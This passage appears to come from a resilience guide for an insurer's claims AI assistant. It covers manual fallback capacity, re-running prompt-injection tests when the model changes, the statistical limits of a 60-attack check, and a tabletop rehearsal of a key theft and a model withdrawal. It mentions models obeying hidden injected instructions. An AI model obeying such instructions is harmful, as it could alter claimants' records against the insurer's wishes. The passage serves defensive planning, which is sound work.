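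The manual process is slower: if a handler needs 30 minutes per claim without the assistant and 10 with it, the day's 200 claims take 100 hours of work instead of 33. The head of claims should therefore decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from people whose homes are uninhabitable. Handlers who joined after the assistant was introduced also need to practise working without it.

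Changing models means repeating the security tests, because a success rate for prompt injection applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions and tools. The new model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored. A new platform may store prompts for longer, filter them differently or leave logging off. The lead developer also repeats the direct test of the connector's permissions, because the new set-up may use a different credential.

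The insurer should run the full tests before it needs the fallback, and again whenever the fallback model or the assistant's instructions change. If it has to use an untested model in an emergency, trying 60 varied attacks would give a rough first check, but even if all 60 failed, the true success rate of attacks could be almost 5%. The assistant should therefore only read records at first, and handlers should enter every change themselves.

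### A two-hour rehearsal

The head of claims, the lead developer, the head of compliance and two members of the security team take part. One more person writes the events and reveals them one at a time.

| Minutes | Event | Expected decisions | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | At 16:30 on a Friday, the evaluation service emails that it has found "suspicious activity" | The security team disconnects the service and phones its contact there to confirm | Someone follows a link in the email, or everyone waits for a manager |
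| 20–45 | The service can't say which keys the intruder took | The team finds every key in the register; the developer replaces them and tries the old ones | An old key still works, or a program stops that nobody knew used it |
| 45–65 | The cloud platform's log contains 3,000 requests from an unknown address, starting nine days ago | The team saves its logs and extends the search further back | The logs cover only seven days |
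| 65–85 | The service reports the theft of 600 traces | The developer finds the insurer's copies and checks them for names; the head of compliance writes down each deadline | People disagree about when the deadlines began, or delay reporting until they have every fact |
| 85–105 | The cloud provider withdraws the assistant's model that evening | The head of claims switches to the fallback without permission to change records, and puts urgent claims first | The fallback's test results are for a retired version, or handlers can't open the policy terms |
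| 105–120 | The events end | The group gives each problem an owner and a date | The list says "improve communication" and names nobody |

The developer works on a copy of the system with test keys and actually revokes them, because talking through the step would not reveal a program that breaks when the keys stop working. The insurer should run the rehearsal twice a year with different events, and at least once without the lead developer, who may be on holiday when a real event occurs.
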